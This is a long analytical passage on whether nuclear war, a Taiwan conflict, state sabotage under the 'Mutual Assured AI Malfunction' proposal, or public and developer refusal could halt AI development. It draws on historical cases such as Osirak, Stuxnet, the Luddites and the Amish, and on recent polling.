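The knowledge of how to build AI would probably survive almost any war that left people alive. Researchers have published the basic methods in papers stored on computers all over the world. Companies keep the weights of their best models secret, but anyone can download those of many slightly weaker ones, and a whole model fits on a few hard drives. Vinge's dumpster divers could therefore find a copy fairly easily. If they also found a few working machines, they could run the model, which takes far less computing power than training it. An AI that could answer questions about chemistry, farming and electrical engineering would be very useful to people who had lost most of their experts, and might speed up the recovery that leads to further AI development.

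Chips outside the combat zone would survive, along with some of the factories that make less advanced chips. According to the research firm Rhodium Group, Taiwan makes 92% of the most advanced logic chips but only a third to a half of the simpler ones. Other countries make the rest, including some that might escape attack, such as Singapore. Engineers could in principle train large models on older chips, but they would need many more of them and much more electricity.

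Some societies might keep functioning through the worst of the cooling. Xia's team found that Australia would do better than nearly everywhere else, mainly because its wheat would still grow well. *Mathematical optimization of frost resistant crop production to ensure food supply* estimates that New Zealand's current frost-resistant crops could supply 74% of the population's dietary energy without a nuclear winter and 29% in a severe one. To close the gap, farmers would have to grow wheat and carrots on up to 38% of the country's cropland, assuming people accepted somewhat smaller rations.

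A surviving country that could feed itself would also need electricity. *Society's Resilience to a Total Loss of Agriculture* (2025) uses current American electricity consumption, about 12,940 kilowatt-hours per person a year, as a cautious benchmark for a society that can still manufacture complex equipment. In that analysis, one typical large nuclear plant would supply two million people, so New Zealand's five million would need the equivalent of two or three, which is feasible. It is much less clear that five million people, or even Australia's 28 million, could rebuild the chip industry, which now draws on specialists from dozens of countries. Researchers seem to have studied how survivors would get food far more closely than how they would make chipmaking equipment such as lithography machines.

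### How long the delay might be

The estimate below is this reference's own, and its numbers are rough judgements. It covers the years from a nuclear war between great powers until somebody can again train a model as large as the largest before the war. It assumes the stages happen one after another, because a fab needs power and trade to run, and new data centres need chips from fabs.

| Stage | Shortest | Longest | What the difference depends on |
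|---|---|---|---|
| Restoring power and trade | 2 years | 30 years | Whether harvests fail, and how many people die |
| Rebuilding fabs and their suppliers | 5 years | 20 years | Whether the toolmakers and their engineers survive |
| Rebuilding the stock of chips | 2 years | 5 years | How much survivors are willing to spend on AI |
| Total | 9 years | 55 years | |

The total depends most on how long it takes to restore power and trade. The longest estimate for this stage is 28 years more than the shortest, compared with 15 for fabs and 3 for the chip stock. Most of that difference comes from the disagreement about soot. With little cooling, restoring power and trade might take 2 to 10 years, for a total of 9 to 35. In Xia's simulations the climate stays disturbed for about a decade, so with severe cooling this stage might take 10 to 30 years, for a total of 17 to 55.

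The table assumes that no large stock of chips survives. If 100,000 H100-equivalents survived in working order, they could perform 10^27 operations, a hundred times the threshold in the Sanders–Casar bill, in about 290 days. They would draw perhaps 140 megawatts, around a twentieth of the output of that large nuclear plant. Their owners could skip the second and third stages and would only need enough stability and electricity to switch the chips on, so the delay would fall to between 2 and 30 years. Chips that run constantly wear out, so the survivors would get a few years of training from them but not a lasting industry.

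AI development might also remain slower than before the war even after the world had recovered to its pre-war level. If AGI was five years away when the war began, and the survivors progressed at only a tenth of the old rate, those five years of work would take fifty, adding 45 years to any total in the table. A poor world with few researchers might well be that slow. On the other hand, it would inherit everything that researchers had already learned, and a government that saw AI as a quick way to regain its strength might put a large share of its resources into developing it.

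Finally, humanity might never recover, in which case the delay would have no upper limit. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) cites the philosopher Toby Ord, who puts the chance that nuclear war causes an existential catastrophe (extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers) this century at about 1 in 1,000. If the chance of an all-out nuclear war this century were 10%, Ord's figure would imply that humanity recovers from 99 in 100 such wars. This is only one person's estimate, and Vinge would say that nobody has the evidence to make it. Still, it suggests that even a terrible war is much more likely to delay AI by decades than to end it.

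### A war over Taiwan

A smaller war could do great damage to AI if it happened in the right place, such as Taiwan. In February 2026, Bloomberg's research arm estimated that if China invaded Taiwan and the United States intervened, the world would lose $10.6 trillion, or 9.6% of its output, in the first year, according to Asia Business Daily's *If War Breaks Out, Korea's Economy Could Shrink 23%*. Taiwan's economy would shrink by 40%, South Korea's by 23%, China's by 11% and the United States' by 6.6%. A blockade without an invasion would cost less, at $2.7 trillion, according to the Institute for Economics & Peace's Vision of Humanity.

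Chips account for a large part of these losses. Rhodium Group calculates that companies dependent on Taiwanese chips might lose as much as $1.6 trillion in revenue a year, and calls this a rough, conservative figure. An earlier Bloomberg analysis in The Day's *Price tag for a war over Taiwan* found that industries using chips as direct inputs produce nearly $6 trillion in value added, 5.6% of the global total. China could not easily capture Taiwan's chipmaking capacity. bne IntelliNews argues that seized factories would be worth little without their engineers, suppliers and designers, and that a war would scatter many of them.

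The loss of Taiwan would stop most of the growth in AI computing power but leave existing machines running. Most AI data centres are in other countries, and their owners could move chips from serving customers to training new models. Algorithms would also keep improving. If the compute needed for a given capability halved every year, then after five years without new chips, developers could do what had once taken 32 times as much hardware. Real progress would be slower, because researchers need computing power to test their ideas. In the meantime, Samsung, Intel and TSMC's Arizona plants would expand. On the assumptions behind the table, replacing Taiwan's output might take five to ten years. AI would advance more slowly during that time, which doesn't meet the definition of a halt.

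The fighting in the Middle East in 2026 affected the chip industry from much further away. Two weeks into the war, Bloomberg's *Iran War Chokepoints Begin to Cast Doubt on Global Chip Supply* (2026) reported fears that the war would cut off materials for chipmaking and raise the price of electricity in Taiwan, although TSMC and government officials offered reassurances. Any disruption that followed did not stop AI development. METR reviewed Anthropic later that year and estimated that the company's models were improving faster than before.

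### War as an accelerator

War can also speed up technology. Physicists discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, and the United States exploded an atomic bomb in July 1945. British codebreakers used Colossus, one of the first electronic computers, from early 1944, and the American army paid for another, ENIAC, to calculate the paths of artillery shells. Penicillin, which had been little developed for a decade after Fleming discovered it, went into mass production because armies needed it. Governments at war spend without much regard for cost and accept risks they would refuse in peacetime, so a government that feared defeat would be unlikely to restrain AI development.

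These successes came from countries whose factories and laboratories were mostly intact. Konrad Zuse completed a working programmable computer, the Z3, in Berlin in 1941, but an Allied air raid destroyed it two years later. The effect of a war on AI therefore depends largely on whether it damages fabs and data centres. A nuclear war that wrecked them would set AI back, but a long conventional war that spared them would probably speed it up, especially for military use. A war over Taiwan might do both, cutting the supply of chips while leading each side to spend as much as it could on using the chips it had.

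War would also make a deliberate halt harder to agree on. In the two-state game, a halt depends on trust, and a government that has just lost cities to an enemy would have very little. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* counts war among the factors that could make AI more dangerous. Some cooperation has followed war, as when the victors of the Second World War founded the United Nations in 1945. But within a few years the United States and the Soviet Union, which had fought on the same side, were building nuclear weapons against each other.

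### The moral objection

People want to halt AI because they fear that it will kill enormous numbers of people or destroy civilisation. A cataclysmic war would also do this, so welcoming one as a way to stop AI means accepting the catastrophe to avoid the risk of it.

In Xia's worst case, a nuclear war would kill about 80% of humanity. Counting only people alive today, a war that completely removed the risk of AI killing everybody would be the lesser evil only if that risk were above 80%. The median machine-learning researcher in the surveys Grace cites puts it at 5–10%. The war would probably not remove the risk either, since the survivors would still have the papers and the model weights.

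The delay wouldn't be worth much either. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* contains a rough guess that the risk of catastrophe starts at 50% and falls by about one percentage point with each extra year of AI safety research. At that rate, thirty peaceful years would lower the risk to 20%, but thirty years of famine and reconstruction would lower it far less, because the researchers would have died or had to turn to growing food.

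Someone who cares mostly about future generations might reply that extinction is far worse than the death of 80% of humanity, because the survivors can have descendants. On that view, a much lower risk from AI could justify a war. But the war would still have to reduce the overall chance of extinction, and a nuclear war could itself cause extinction. The survivors would also have to face AI later, when they would probably be poorer and trust each other less.

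## Strikes and sabotage against AI projects

A state that wanted to stop a rival's AI could corrupt a training run, cut off a data centre's power or bomb the building instead of fighting a general war. These are uses of limited force, in which the attacker aims to stop or delay a particular AI project, not to conquer the country or wreck its economy. But the country under attack has to guess what limits the attacker has set for itself.

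Data centres are already military targets. In March 2026, while fighting the United States, Iran hit Amazon sites in Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates. Those attacks were part of a wider war, but a state could also strike to prevent superintelligence, and some strategists think the threat of such a strike might be enough to hold AI back.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that a state with sole control of superintelligence could dominate all the others, and that a state that lost control of it would endanger them too. Either prospect gives rivals a reason to sabotage a state's project before it succeeds. A government that expects sabotage has less reason to try to build superintelligence, and may agree to go slower if its rivals do too. The paper calls the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Dan Hendrycks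 directs the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI.

The attacker would start with measures milder than missile strikes and escalate in steps. This gives the rival a chance to back down at each step and lets the attacker find out whether the milder measures are enough.

| Step | What it might do to the rival's AI | What could go wrong |
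|---|---|---|
| Covert sabotage | Spoil a training run or damage some hardware | The rival takes it for a fault and misses the warning |
| Open cyberattack | Shut data centres until engineers repair them | The rival answers with something worse than a cyberattack |
| Strikes on data centres | Destroy hardware that takes months or years to replace | People die, and the rival treats the strike as the start of a war |
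| Attacks on targets unrelated to AI | Put pressure on the government to give in | General war |

Hendrycks and colleagues want states to explain this escalation ladder to each other in advance, build data centres far from cities, and open them to inspection so that nobody attacks one that only runs consumer services.

The paper predicts that states will behave like this anyway, and it also recommends that they make the arrangement more stable. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, complain that the paper blurs these two claims. A government could accept the prediction and still decide to protect its data centres so well that nobody could sabotage them.

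MAIM works differently from mutually assured destruction, which its name echoes. Nuclear deterrence punishes an attack after it has happened, and it is stable because neither side can escape punishment by striking first, whereas MAIM depends on striking first. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay for the American research institute RAND, says that this reverses the logic of the Cold War. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, largely accept the difference. They call the nuclear parallel a teaching aid and instead liken MAIM to American efforts to disrupt Iran's nuclear programme. They also ask less of MAIM than of nuclear deterrence, since it only has to hold for some years, until states can reach an agreement they can verify.

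### Seeing how close a rival is

To use MAIM, a state has to know when its rival is getting close. Hendrycks proposes that the trigger be an "intelligence recursion", in which thousands of AIs do AI research without human help. He expects one to last months and be visible from outside.

*Refining MAIM* (2025) is the most systematic criticism of mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM). David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley non-profit, wrote it in a personal capacity. He takes seven conditions for successful deterrence from the military literature. Three concern the red line: the rival can't get what it wants without crossing it, the deterring state can monitor it, and both sides know where it is. He thinks MAIM fails mainly on these three. Companies hand research over to AI gradually, so a state can use what strategists call salami slicing, advancing in small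 steps that never give its rivals an obvious moment to act.

When METR reviewed Anthropic from inside the company, it could estimate only very roughly how much AI had sped up the research. A foreign intelligence service would need a better estimate and would have to make it from outside.

Spies can count chips and photograph data centres, but they cannot detect a better algorithm that way. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) gives the example of DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose R1 model surprised senior officials of both the Biden and Trump administrations in January 2025. DeepSeek had needed much less money and infrastructure than its American competitors. Conversely, if China stockpiled chips for a national cloud-computing service, Washington might mistake this for a rush to build superintelligence.

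False alarms could easily outnumber real ones. Suppose, for illustration, that one project in twenty is close to superintelligence, and that spies recognise 90% of those but also raise the alarm over 10% of the harmless ones. Out of 1,000 projects, they would raise 45 correct alarms and 95 false ones, so about two alarms in three would be wrong. A frightened government might attack anyway. If it counts domination by a rival as a loss of 100 and the consequences of a successful strike as a loss of 20, striking looks better, because waiting after an alarm that has a 32% chance of being correct carries an expected loss of 32.

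Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence does not need an exact line. American generals have indicated that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons, and nobody has tested how destructive it would have to be. But everyone agrees that taking down a country's power grid is a hostile act, whereas training a better model is ordinary business, so a government might not realise that its companies had come close to provoking an attack.

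They also hope that the threat of sabotage will persuade states to accept inspections, which would make the line easier to watch. Abecassis finds this circular, because a state needs inspections to know when to carry out the threat, and needs a believable threat to get the inspections. He would draw the line much earlier, at the making of advanced chips or the gathering of large numbers of them in data centres, because outsiders can observe those far more easily than the automation of research. But states would then also have to give up some of the harmless uses of advanced AI.

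### What sabotage can achieve

Frontier AI is currently an unusually good target. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that training needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in buildings so large and hot that companies can't easily put them underground. They add that most laboratories have lax security, and that a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years.

Damaging a project is much easier than stopping it, though. Developers save copies of a model as they train it, so if they notice that someone has interfered, they lose only the work since the last good copy. Hardware is harder to replace, but an attacker has to reach a lot of it. If developers can spread the work evenly over the chips that survive, destroying a fraction *f* of them multiplies the length of a training run by

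1 / (1 − *f*).

Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, probably affected about 11% of the machines it could have reached, according to MIRI. If an attack on an AI project destroyed the same share of its chips, a 100-day training run would take 112 days. Losing half the chips would extend the run to 200 days, and losing 90% would extend it to 1,000, though the developer could probably buy new chips before then.

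Mazarr and two RAND colleagues argued in an earlier essay that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. An attacker may not need to hit that many while the largest training runs take place at a few sites. But an attack on those sites would give the rival a strong reason to disperse its AI training, and Wildeford and Delaney expect that developers could move a run to other facilities, link smaller ones together or build in hardened locations.

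Abecassis has also watched two tabletop exercises in which people play governments during an AI race. The American and Chinese teams commonly sabotaged each other's projects in secret. Both projects kept advancing, but more slowly, and he had not yet seen spying, cyberattacks or physical strikes halt AI development in any game. This is weak evidence, because the players are guessing about the effects of their attacks, but it suggests that people who work on the problem professionally expect sabotage to slow a project down.

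A slowdown might be enough for some purposes. A state that only wants to avoid falling behind can succeed by stealing its rival's model weights, which is why a commenter defending the paper under Wildeford and Delaney's article counts theft as a form of maiming. But theft doesn't help anyone who wants a halt, because it leaves the first project running and gives a second country the means to continue.

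### Osirak, Stuxnet and the strikes on Iran

Attacks on nuclear programmes provide the closest evidence of whether strikes on AI projects could work. On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a reactor that France had supplied to Iraq. In *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer found that the raid prompted Saddam Hussein to start a secret weapons programme, although many people regard it as the model of a successful preventive strike. Before the attack, she found, Iraq had no organised weapons programme, only scientists exploring their options without clear direction from the leadership. The secret programme had far more money and people, and a decade after the raid Iraq was on the threshold of being able to build a bomb.

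The opposing view is that without the raid Iraq might have had a bomb by 1991, when it was at war with an American-led coalition. Dick Cheney, then US defence secretary, later thanked the Israeli air force's former commander for making that war easier. Braut-Hegghammer partly agrees, because losing the reactor forced Iraq onto a slower and more difficult technical route. The two sides disagree about what Iraq would have done if Israel had left the reactor alone. French technicians and international inspectors would have been watching it, which would have made it hard to divert material for a weapon. After the raid Iraq worked in secret until the war and the inspections ended the programme, which inspectors arriving in 1991 found to be much larger than they had expected.

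Hendrycks and colleagues cite Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010, as a model for covert sabotage. Most experts attribute the worm to the United States and Israel, though neither government has acknowledged it. It broke centrifuges at Iran's Natanz plant for months before anyone there understood why, and it did not kill anyone or start a war. Iran replaced the broken machines and later enriched more uranium than before.

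In June 2025 Israel and then the United States bombed Iran's main enrichment sites, and Israel also killed a number of nuclear scientists. American estimates of the delay to Iran's nuclear programme ranged from a few months, in an early intelligence assessment, to about two years, according to the Pentagon. Before the attacks, the International Atomic Energy Agency had estimated that Iran held about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, which is close to weapons grade. The strikes made the programme harder to monitor, because Iran then restricted the agency's access, and in the following months inspectors could not confirm where the uranium was. The strikes also did not settle the dispute, and by March 2026 the United States and Iran were at war.

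The political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps collected every instance from 1941 to 2000 in which a state attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered it. *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2010) found that states were more likely to do so against a highly autocratic country, one they had fought before, or one whose foreign policy interests diverged from theirs. *Attacking the Atom* (2011) examined whether the attacks had worked. Some had delayed the target's nuclear program, but more through indirect effects than through the destruction itself. Osirak is an example, because France never rebuilt the reactor.

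An AI project would be harder to destroy than a nuclear programme in most respects. Iran could hide 440 kilograms of uranium but not copy it, whereas a company can keep copies of a model's weights in several countries. A data centre that trains a frontier model may also serve hospitals and banks, so a strike would harm people with no connection to AI. These civilian uses give the owner a legitimate reason to run many such sites.

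AI is more exposed in one respect, because it depends on a handful of foreign suppliers. Fuhrmann and Kreps found that the indirect effects of an attack matter most. If that holds for AI, a strike would cause the longest delay by frightening TSMC, ASML and their governments into refusing to replace what it destroyed. China would be easier to delay this way than the United States, which has some of those suppliers on its side.

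### Would anyone carry out the threat?

Wildeford and Delaney's main reason for doubt is that the target could deter the attack. The 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review said that the United States might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China's leaders would therefore have to risk nuclear war now to prevent a future American domination that might never come.

How sure they would need to be depends partly on whether superintelligence could defeat nuclear weapons. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, doubt that it easily could. Warheads use old, simple technology, the weapons are not on a hackable network, and a quiet submarine in an ocean is hard to detect, however clever the listener. If Goldstein and Salib are right, a country that lost the race would lose influence abroad and most of its proxy wars, but could still protect its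 own territory. Few governments would start a war with a nuclear power to prevent those losses.

Another problem is that attacking a data centre seems outrageous and training an AI does not. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that norms change, and that mutually assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. They also say that a bid for dominance through superintelligence could be considered an act of war, which would make sabotage self-defence. Israel also claimed self-defence when it bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, and the UN Security Council unanimously condemned the raid. But the reactor had already been destroyed by then, and a government that expected to lose its independence might not care about a resolution.

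Even a believable threat may not deter a state. Iskander Rehman and his RAND colleagues, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, argue that a state which halts its own programme suffers essentially the same loss as one whose programme a rival destroys, so it might as well carry on and hope the rival doesn't stop it. This is true of the superintelligence project considered alone, but the state also has an AI industry to lose. If it stops short of the red line, it keeps its data centres and can go on selling ordinary AI, both of which it may lose to a strike if it crosses the line.

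Hendrycks and Khoja also make the more modest argument that even a rival determined to build superintelligence would have to spend heavily on protecting its data centres, leaving less for research. This would slow the rival somewhat, but the protection would also make it harder to stop.

### Keeping a limited attack limited

In the worst case, mutual threats make each side more likely to attack early, because a state that expects its rival to strike has a reason to strike first, and the rival knows this. Mazarr and his colleagues warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", with each side examining the other's research for signs of danger and often misreading them. Goldstein and Salib describe how the danger could spread to nuclear weapons. A government that feared losing its arsenal to a rival's AI might let more people order a launch, or build a "dead hand" system that fires automatically.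 Either step would make an accidental nuclear war more likely, and a government could take it even if no one had attacked a data centre.

Hendrycks and Khoja say that critics blame MAIM for dangers that any race to superintelligence would bring. Russia, for example, has a weak AI industry and might prefer a preventive war to being left behind if it had no milder way to interfere. They argue that an agreed escalation ladder would make states' responses more predictable and less panicked. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) takes a position between theirs and the critics', treating escalation as a serious drawback of deterrence but noting that the risk also rises if states simply race.

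I think what each state can see matters more than an orderly series of warnings, which helps only if the two governments agree about what is happening. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) says stability depends on each side being able to see and sabotage the other's projects, and notes that states could deliberately improve both abilities.

Researchers at RAND propose protecting AI projects from attack instead. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive through many small, uneven steps, with no single moment that gives one country control of the world. He therefore proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI, while each disperses and hardens its own. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also recommend making the AI industry more resilient, and say they do not aim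 to restrict the pace of progress. These measures may well reduce the chance of war, but they would also make AI harder to stop by force, even for a group of states trying to enforce a treaty.

### Yudkowsky's rogue data centre

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, believes that superhuman AI built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. In March 2023 he declined to sign the open letter asking for a six-month pause, because he thought it asked for too little, and wrote *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut It All Down* for Time. He called for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with governments tracking every AI chip sold. If a country outside the agreement built a forbidden cluster, the others should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike", as quoted by MIRI. He added that nuclear powers should accept some risk of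 a nuclear exchange if necessary to prevent large training runs.

Critics accused Yudkowsky of inviting nuclear war, and some accused him of calling for nuclear strikes. He answered that he had not proposed using nuclear weapons first. He said he meant that states should enforce a treaty openly and predictably, so that any country could avoid an attack by complying. He also said he opposed violence by individuals.

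Yudkowsky's proposal avoids some of MAIM's problems. A forbidden cluster of chips is much easier to recognise than an intelligence recursion, and if both the United States and China had signed the treaty, a country building one would probably be weaker than either. But the charge that the proposal invites nuclear war is fair if that country has nuclear weapons. Yudkowsky knowingly accepts some of that risk, so the dispute is about how much risk is justified in carrying out a strike.

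A rough calculation, counting only people alive today, shows what the answer depends on. In the worst case that Lili Xia's team modelled, nuclear war kills about 80% of humanity. If a strike has a probability *e* of starting such a war, and lowers the probability that AI kills everyone by Δ, it saves lives on average only if

Δ > 0.8 × *e*.

With a 10% chance of nuclear war, the strike would have to lower the risk from AI by more than 8 percentage points. For a researcher who puts that risk at 5–10%, almost no strike could do this. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* gives a rough guess that each extra year of safety research lowers the risk by about one point. A strike that gained two years would then be worthwhile only if the chance of nuclear war was below 2.5%. Yudkowsky would reject both estimates. He thinks the forbidden run itself might kill everyone, and that a strike could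 preserve a moratorium that everyone else was keeping. In that case the strike might lower the risk from AI by 50 points or more, which would outweigh even a large risk of nuclear war. If the treaty was already falling apart, the same strike would delay AI only by the time it took to rebuild the data centre.

### How much delay to expect

Delaney, in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, puts numbers on the chance that MAIM slows AI, taking the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur. He gives 70% to China expecting a lone American superintelligence to disempower it. If so, he gives 60% to China attacking in ways that delay American AI by at least six months, and if that happens too, 60% to the United States backing down instead of risking a world war. Multiplying the three gives

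0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 25%,

which he describes as the chance that this dynamic slows AI by six months or more. By his own definition, though, the delay has already happened if the first two are true, and the chance of that is 42%. The 25% is better read as the chance that attacks cause a delay and the United States then gives way. If each of his three estimates were ten points lower, it would fall to 15%.

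These are one person's guesses, and six months is far short of a halt. If the United States backed down, the delay could last much longer, but Delaney thinks this would depend on whether each side could verify that the other was complying. *Against racing to AGI* gives another reason to expect any such arrangement to be temporary. As chips and algorithms improve, a dangerous project will need less hardware, and rivals will have fewer and smaller targets to find.

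## Refusing to build it: relinquishment, public rejection and developers' own restraint

War and sabotage stop people who want to keep building AI. Development could also stop because people no longer want AI, which Chalmers calls disinclination. Engineers could decline to build it, investors to fund it, or customers to use it.

Funders have given up on AI before. The legal scholar Matthijs Maas recounts in *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) that in the early 1990s DARPA, the US military's research agency, ended a ten-year programme to develop "machines that think" and moved the money to more practical computing. DARPA stopped because it was disappointed with AI, and funders came back once AI began to work. Today's systems work well, so people who refuse them now need a different motive, such as fear or moral objection.

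Refusal can also range in scope from rejecting superintelligence but keeping translation software, to rejecting all AI, to rejecting industrial technology altogether. Fewer people will join a broader refusal because they have to give up more, but with a narrow one it can be hard to tell forbidden work from similar work that is permitted.

### Joy's case for relinquishment

Relinquishment means choosing not to develop a technology because it seems too dangerous. Joy (2000), in *Why the future doesn't need us*, made the best-known case for it. He was worried about genetic engineering, robotics (in which he included intelligent machines) and nanotechnology, the building of devices from individual molecules. His argument runs as follows:

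1. The products of these technologies can copy themselves. A bomb explodes once, but one engineered germ or self-copying robot can become many.
2. Making them will take knowledge, without rare materials or large plants, so individuals and small groups will be able to cause mass destruction.
3. Companies develop them for profit, and competition pushes everyone forward.
4. Defences will not save us. The nanotechnology pioneer Eric Drexler had proposed a kind of immune system for the planet that would destroy dangerous replicators, but Joy thought it might attack the living world instead. Escaping into space would leave most people behind, and the danger might follow the rest.
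5. The only realistic option is to give up the most dangerous technologies, "by limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge".

The American decision to abandon biological weapons without waiting for anyone else encouraged Joy. But he also wanted inspections on an unprecedented scale, and he expected companies and citizens to resist the loss of privacy. He wanted scientists to adopt a code of conduct like the Hippocratic oath and to report violations, even if they suffered greatly for it.

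His second premise is wrong about frontier AI, at least for now, because few organisations have enough chips to train it. The premise is closer to the truth for finished models, which a small group can copy and run.

Michael Dertouzos, a computer scientist at MIT, objected that nobody can tell in advance which technologies to forgo. In Foresight Institute's *MIT's Dertouzos replies to Bill Joy*, he says people can't even agree whether cars have been good for society. Joy's forecasts give this some support. He thought that "assemblers", nanomachines that could build almost anything, were quite likely within 20 years, and nobody has made one. A ban on nanotechnology in 2000 would have sacrificed useful research to prevent something that didn't arrive. But Dertouzos also said that faster chips would not necessarily make machines smarter, and faster chips turned out to be a large part of what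 AI needed.

### How much to give up

Ray Kurzweil, the inventor whose predictions had alarmed Joy, agreed with him about the dangers but not the remedy. In *Promise and Peril*, Kurzweil (2000) argued that the real disagreement was over how much technology to relinquish. The last column of the table adds rough counterparts in AI.

| What people give up | Kurzweil's example | His view | Counterpart in AI |
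|---|---|---|---|
| All modern technology | The programme of Ted Kaczynski, the "Unabomber" | Neither desirable nor feasible | Abandoning computers |
| A whole field | Nanotechnology | Untenable | Abandoning machine learning |
| One dangerous kind of product | Machines that can copy themselves in the natural environment | Part of a responsible approach | Abandoning models that can copy themselves to other computers |

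Kurzweil argued against relinquishing a whole field because doing so would deny treatments to people with cancer and other diseases. He also argued that nanotechnology was the result of countless projects making things smaller for their own purposes, so there was no central effort to cancel. He added that a ban would drive the work underground, where terrorists and other irresponsible people would have a monopoly on the expertise.

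Kurzweil preferred "fine-grained" relinquishment. One proposal, by the nanotechnologist Ralph Merkle, would require a machine to fetch the instructions for copying itself from a secure central server, so it could not multiply on its own. In a letter to Wired, Kurzweil conceded that such measures would not solve the problem by themselves, but said they would give people more time to develop defences.

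The argument that restrictions would drive work underground is weaker for frontier AI than for genetic engineering. Ten thousand H100s would draw about 14 megawatts, and few terrorist groups could buy, power and conceal them. It will become stronger if algorithmic progress lets people do the same work with a few dozen chips.

A ban on superintelligence is narrower than giving up a field, but it lacks the sharp boundary of Kurzweil's example, whether a machine can copy itself in the wild. One AI model may be only slightly more capable than the last, so developers who want to avoid only the dangerous models may not recognise them until after training.

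### Rejecting industrial technology as a whole

Some critics think rejecting particular technologies is useless. The French sociologist Jacques Ellul set out the theory in *The Technological Society* (1954). He used "technique" to mean any method that people adopt because it is the most efficient, including advertising and management as well as machinery. Once a society judges methods by their efficiency, he argued, it no longer really chooses between them. The most efficient method displaces the others, and when it causes problems, people look for another technique to solve them. On this view, banning one machine achieves little, because a society that still thinks this way will soon produce another. Ellul rejected violence and offered no plan for bringing the system down.

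Kaczynski, a former mathematician, planned to destroy industrial society. His bombs killed three people and injured many others over 17 years. In the manifesto that newspapers published in 1995, he argued that nobody can reform technology piecemeal, because its parts depend on one another. Modern medicine, for example, needs chemistry, physics, computing and a rich economy to pay for it, so a society cannot keep the medicine and discard the rest.

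Joy called Kaczynski's actions murderous but admitted seeing merit in one passage. The passage predicts that people will let machines make more and more decisions because machines make better ones, until society is so complex that only machines can run it and turning them off "would amount to suicide".

Rejecting industry fails as a way to stop AI because almost nobody could do without industry. Close to half of humanity eats food grown with synthetic nitrogen fertiliser, which comes from large chemical plants. Ending industrial production would cause famine on the scale of a nuclear war, so people would refuse, and anyone who tried to force them would have to defeat every industrial state. A country that gave up its industry would be unable to defend itself against those that kept theirs.

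The premise is also too strong. Governments took the lead out of petrol without giving up cars. Kurzweil agreed with Kaczynski that the benefits and dangers of technology are deeply entangled, but hospitals and power stations ran without frontier AI in 2020. Doing without it may become harder as more organisations come to rely on it. The passage about dependence therefore supports refusing early more than it supports refusing everything.

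Kaczynski's violence did not slow the development of computers. Publishing his manifesto led to his arrest, because his brother recognised the ideas in it. In November 2025 OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices after an alleged threat from a man previously associated with the protest group Stop AI. The group stressed its commitment to non-violence, and OpenAI continued developing AI.

### What the Luddites and the Amish achieved

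The Luddites were English textile workers who smashed machines between 1811 and 1816. Most did not object to machinery itself. The stocking-makers of Nottinghamshire had worked on knitting frames for generations, and they mainly attacked the frames of employers who cut wages or sold shoddy goods. In Yorkshire, the croppers, who trimmed the surface of woollen cloth by hand, attacked machines that did the same job.

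The government sent about 12,000 troops, and Parliament made frame-breaking punishable by death. In January 1813 the authorities hanged 17 men at York, three of them for murdering a mill owner. Some employers in Nottinghamshire raised wages for a while, but the croppers' trade disappeared within a few decades.

English farm workers had more success in 1830, when they destroyed hundreds of threshing machines in the Swing riots. The historians Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé concluded that the machines did not return on the old scale for many years. Labour was cheap, so a threshing machine saved a farmer little money, and many farmers were willing to do without one. The owners of frontier AI systems would lose far more by giving them up.

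The Amish, a Christian group of about 400,000 people in North America, have practised fine-grained relinquishment for more than a century, refusing some uses of technology and allowing others. Each congregation agrees on its own rules, and its members consider whether a device would weaken their community. Most keep telephones out of their houses, but many share one in a shed. They generally refuse electricity from the public grid but may use batteries or diesel engines.

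The Amish have needed more than willingness to do this. People raised Amish decide as adults whether to be baptised, and most join the church, but a congregation can shun a baptised member who breaks the rules. The Amish also rely on outsiders for steel, engines, hospitals and military protection.

Amish refusal has never stopped anyone else from making telephones or cars. It didn't need to, because a community can live without them while its neighbours use them. A community that refused AI could also keep its way of life for a time. But if the people who fear superintelligence are right, a machine built elsewhere could kill even people who had never used a computer.

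In Frank Herbert's novel *Dune* (1965), humanity has destroyed all thinking machines in a crusade called the Butlerian Jihad. People now use the phrase for an imagined uprising against AI.

### What the public wants

In late September 2026 AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and a research institute at the University of Chicago, surveyed 2,140 American adults about the pace of AI development in the United States. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% thought it was too fast and 8% too slow, with a margin of error of 2.9 points. Among Democrats 76% said too fast, as did 54% of Republicans. *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast* (Pointer, 2026) reports that 70% of people under 30 and 60% of those aged 60 or over said the same.

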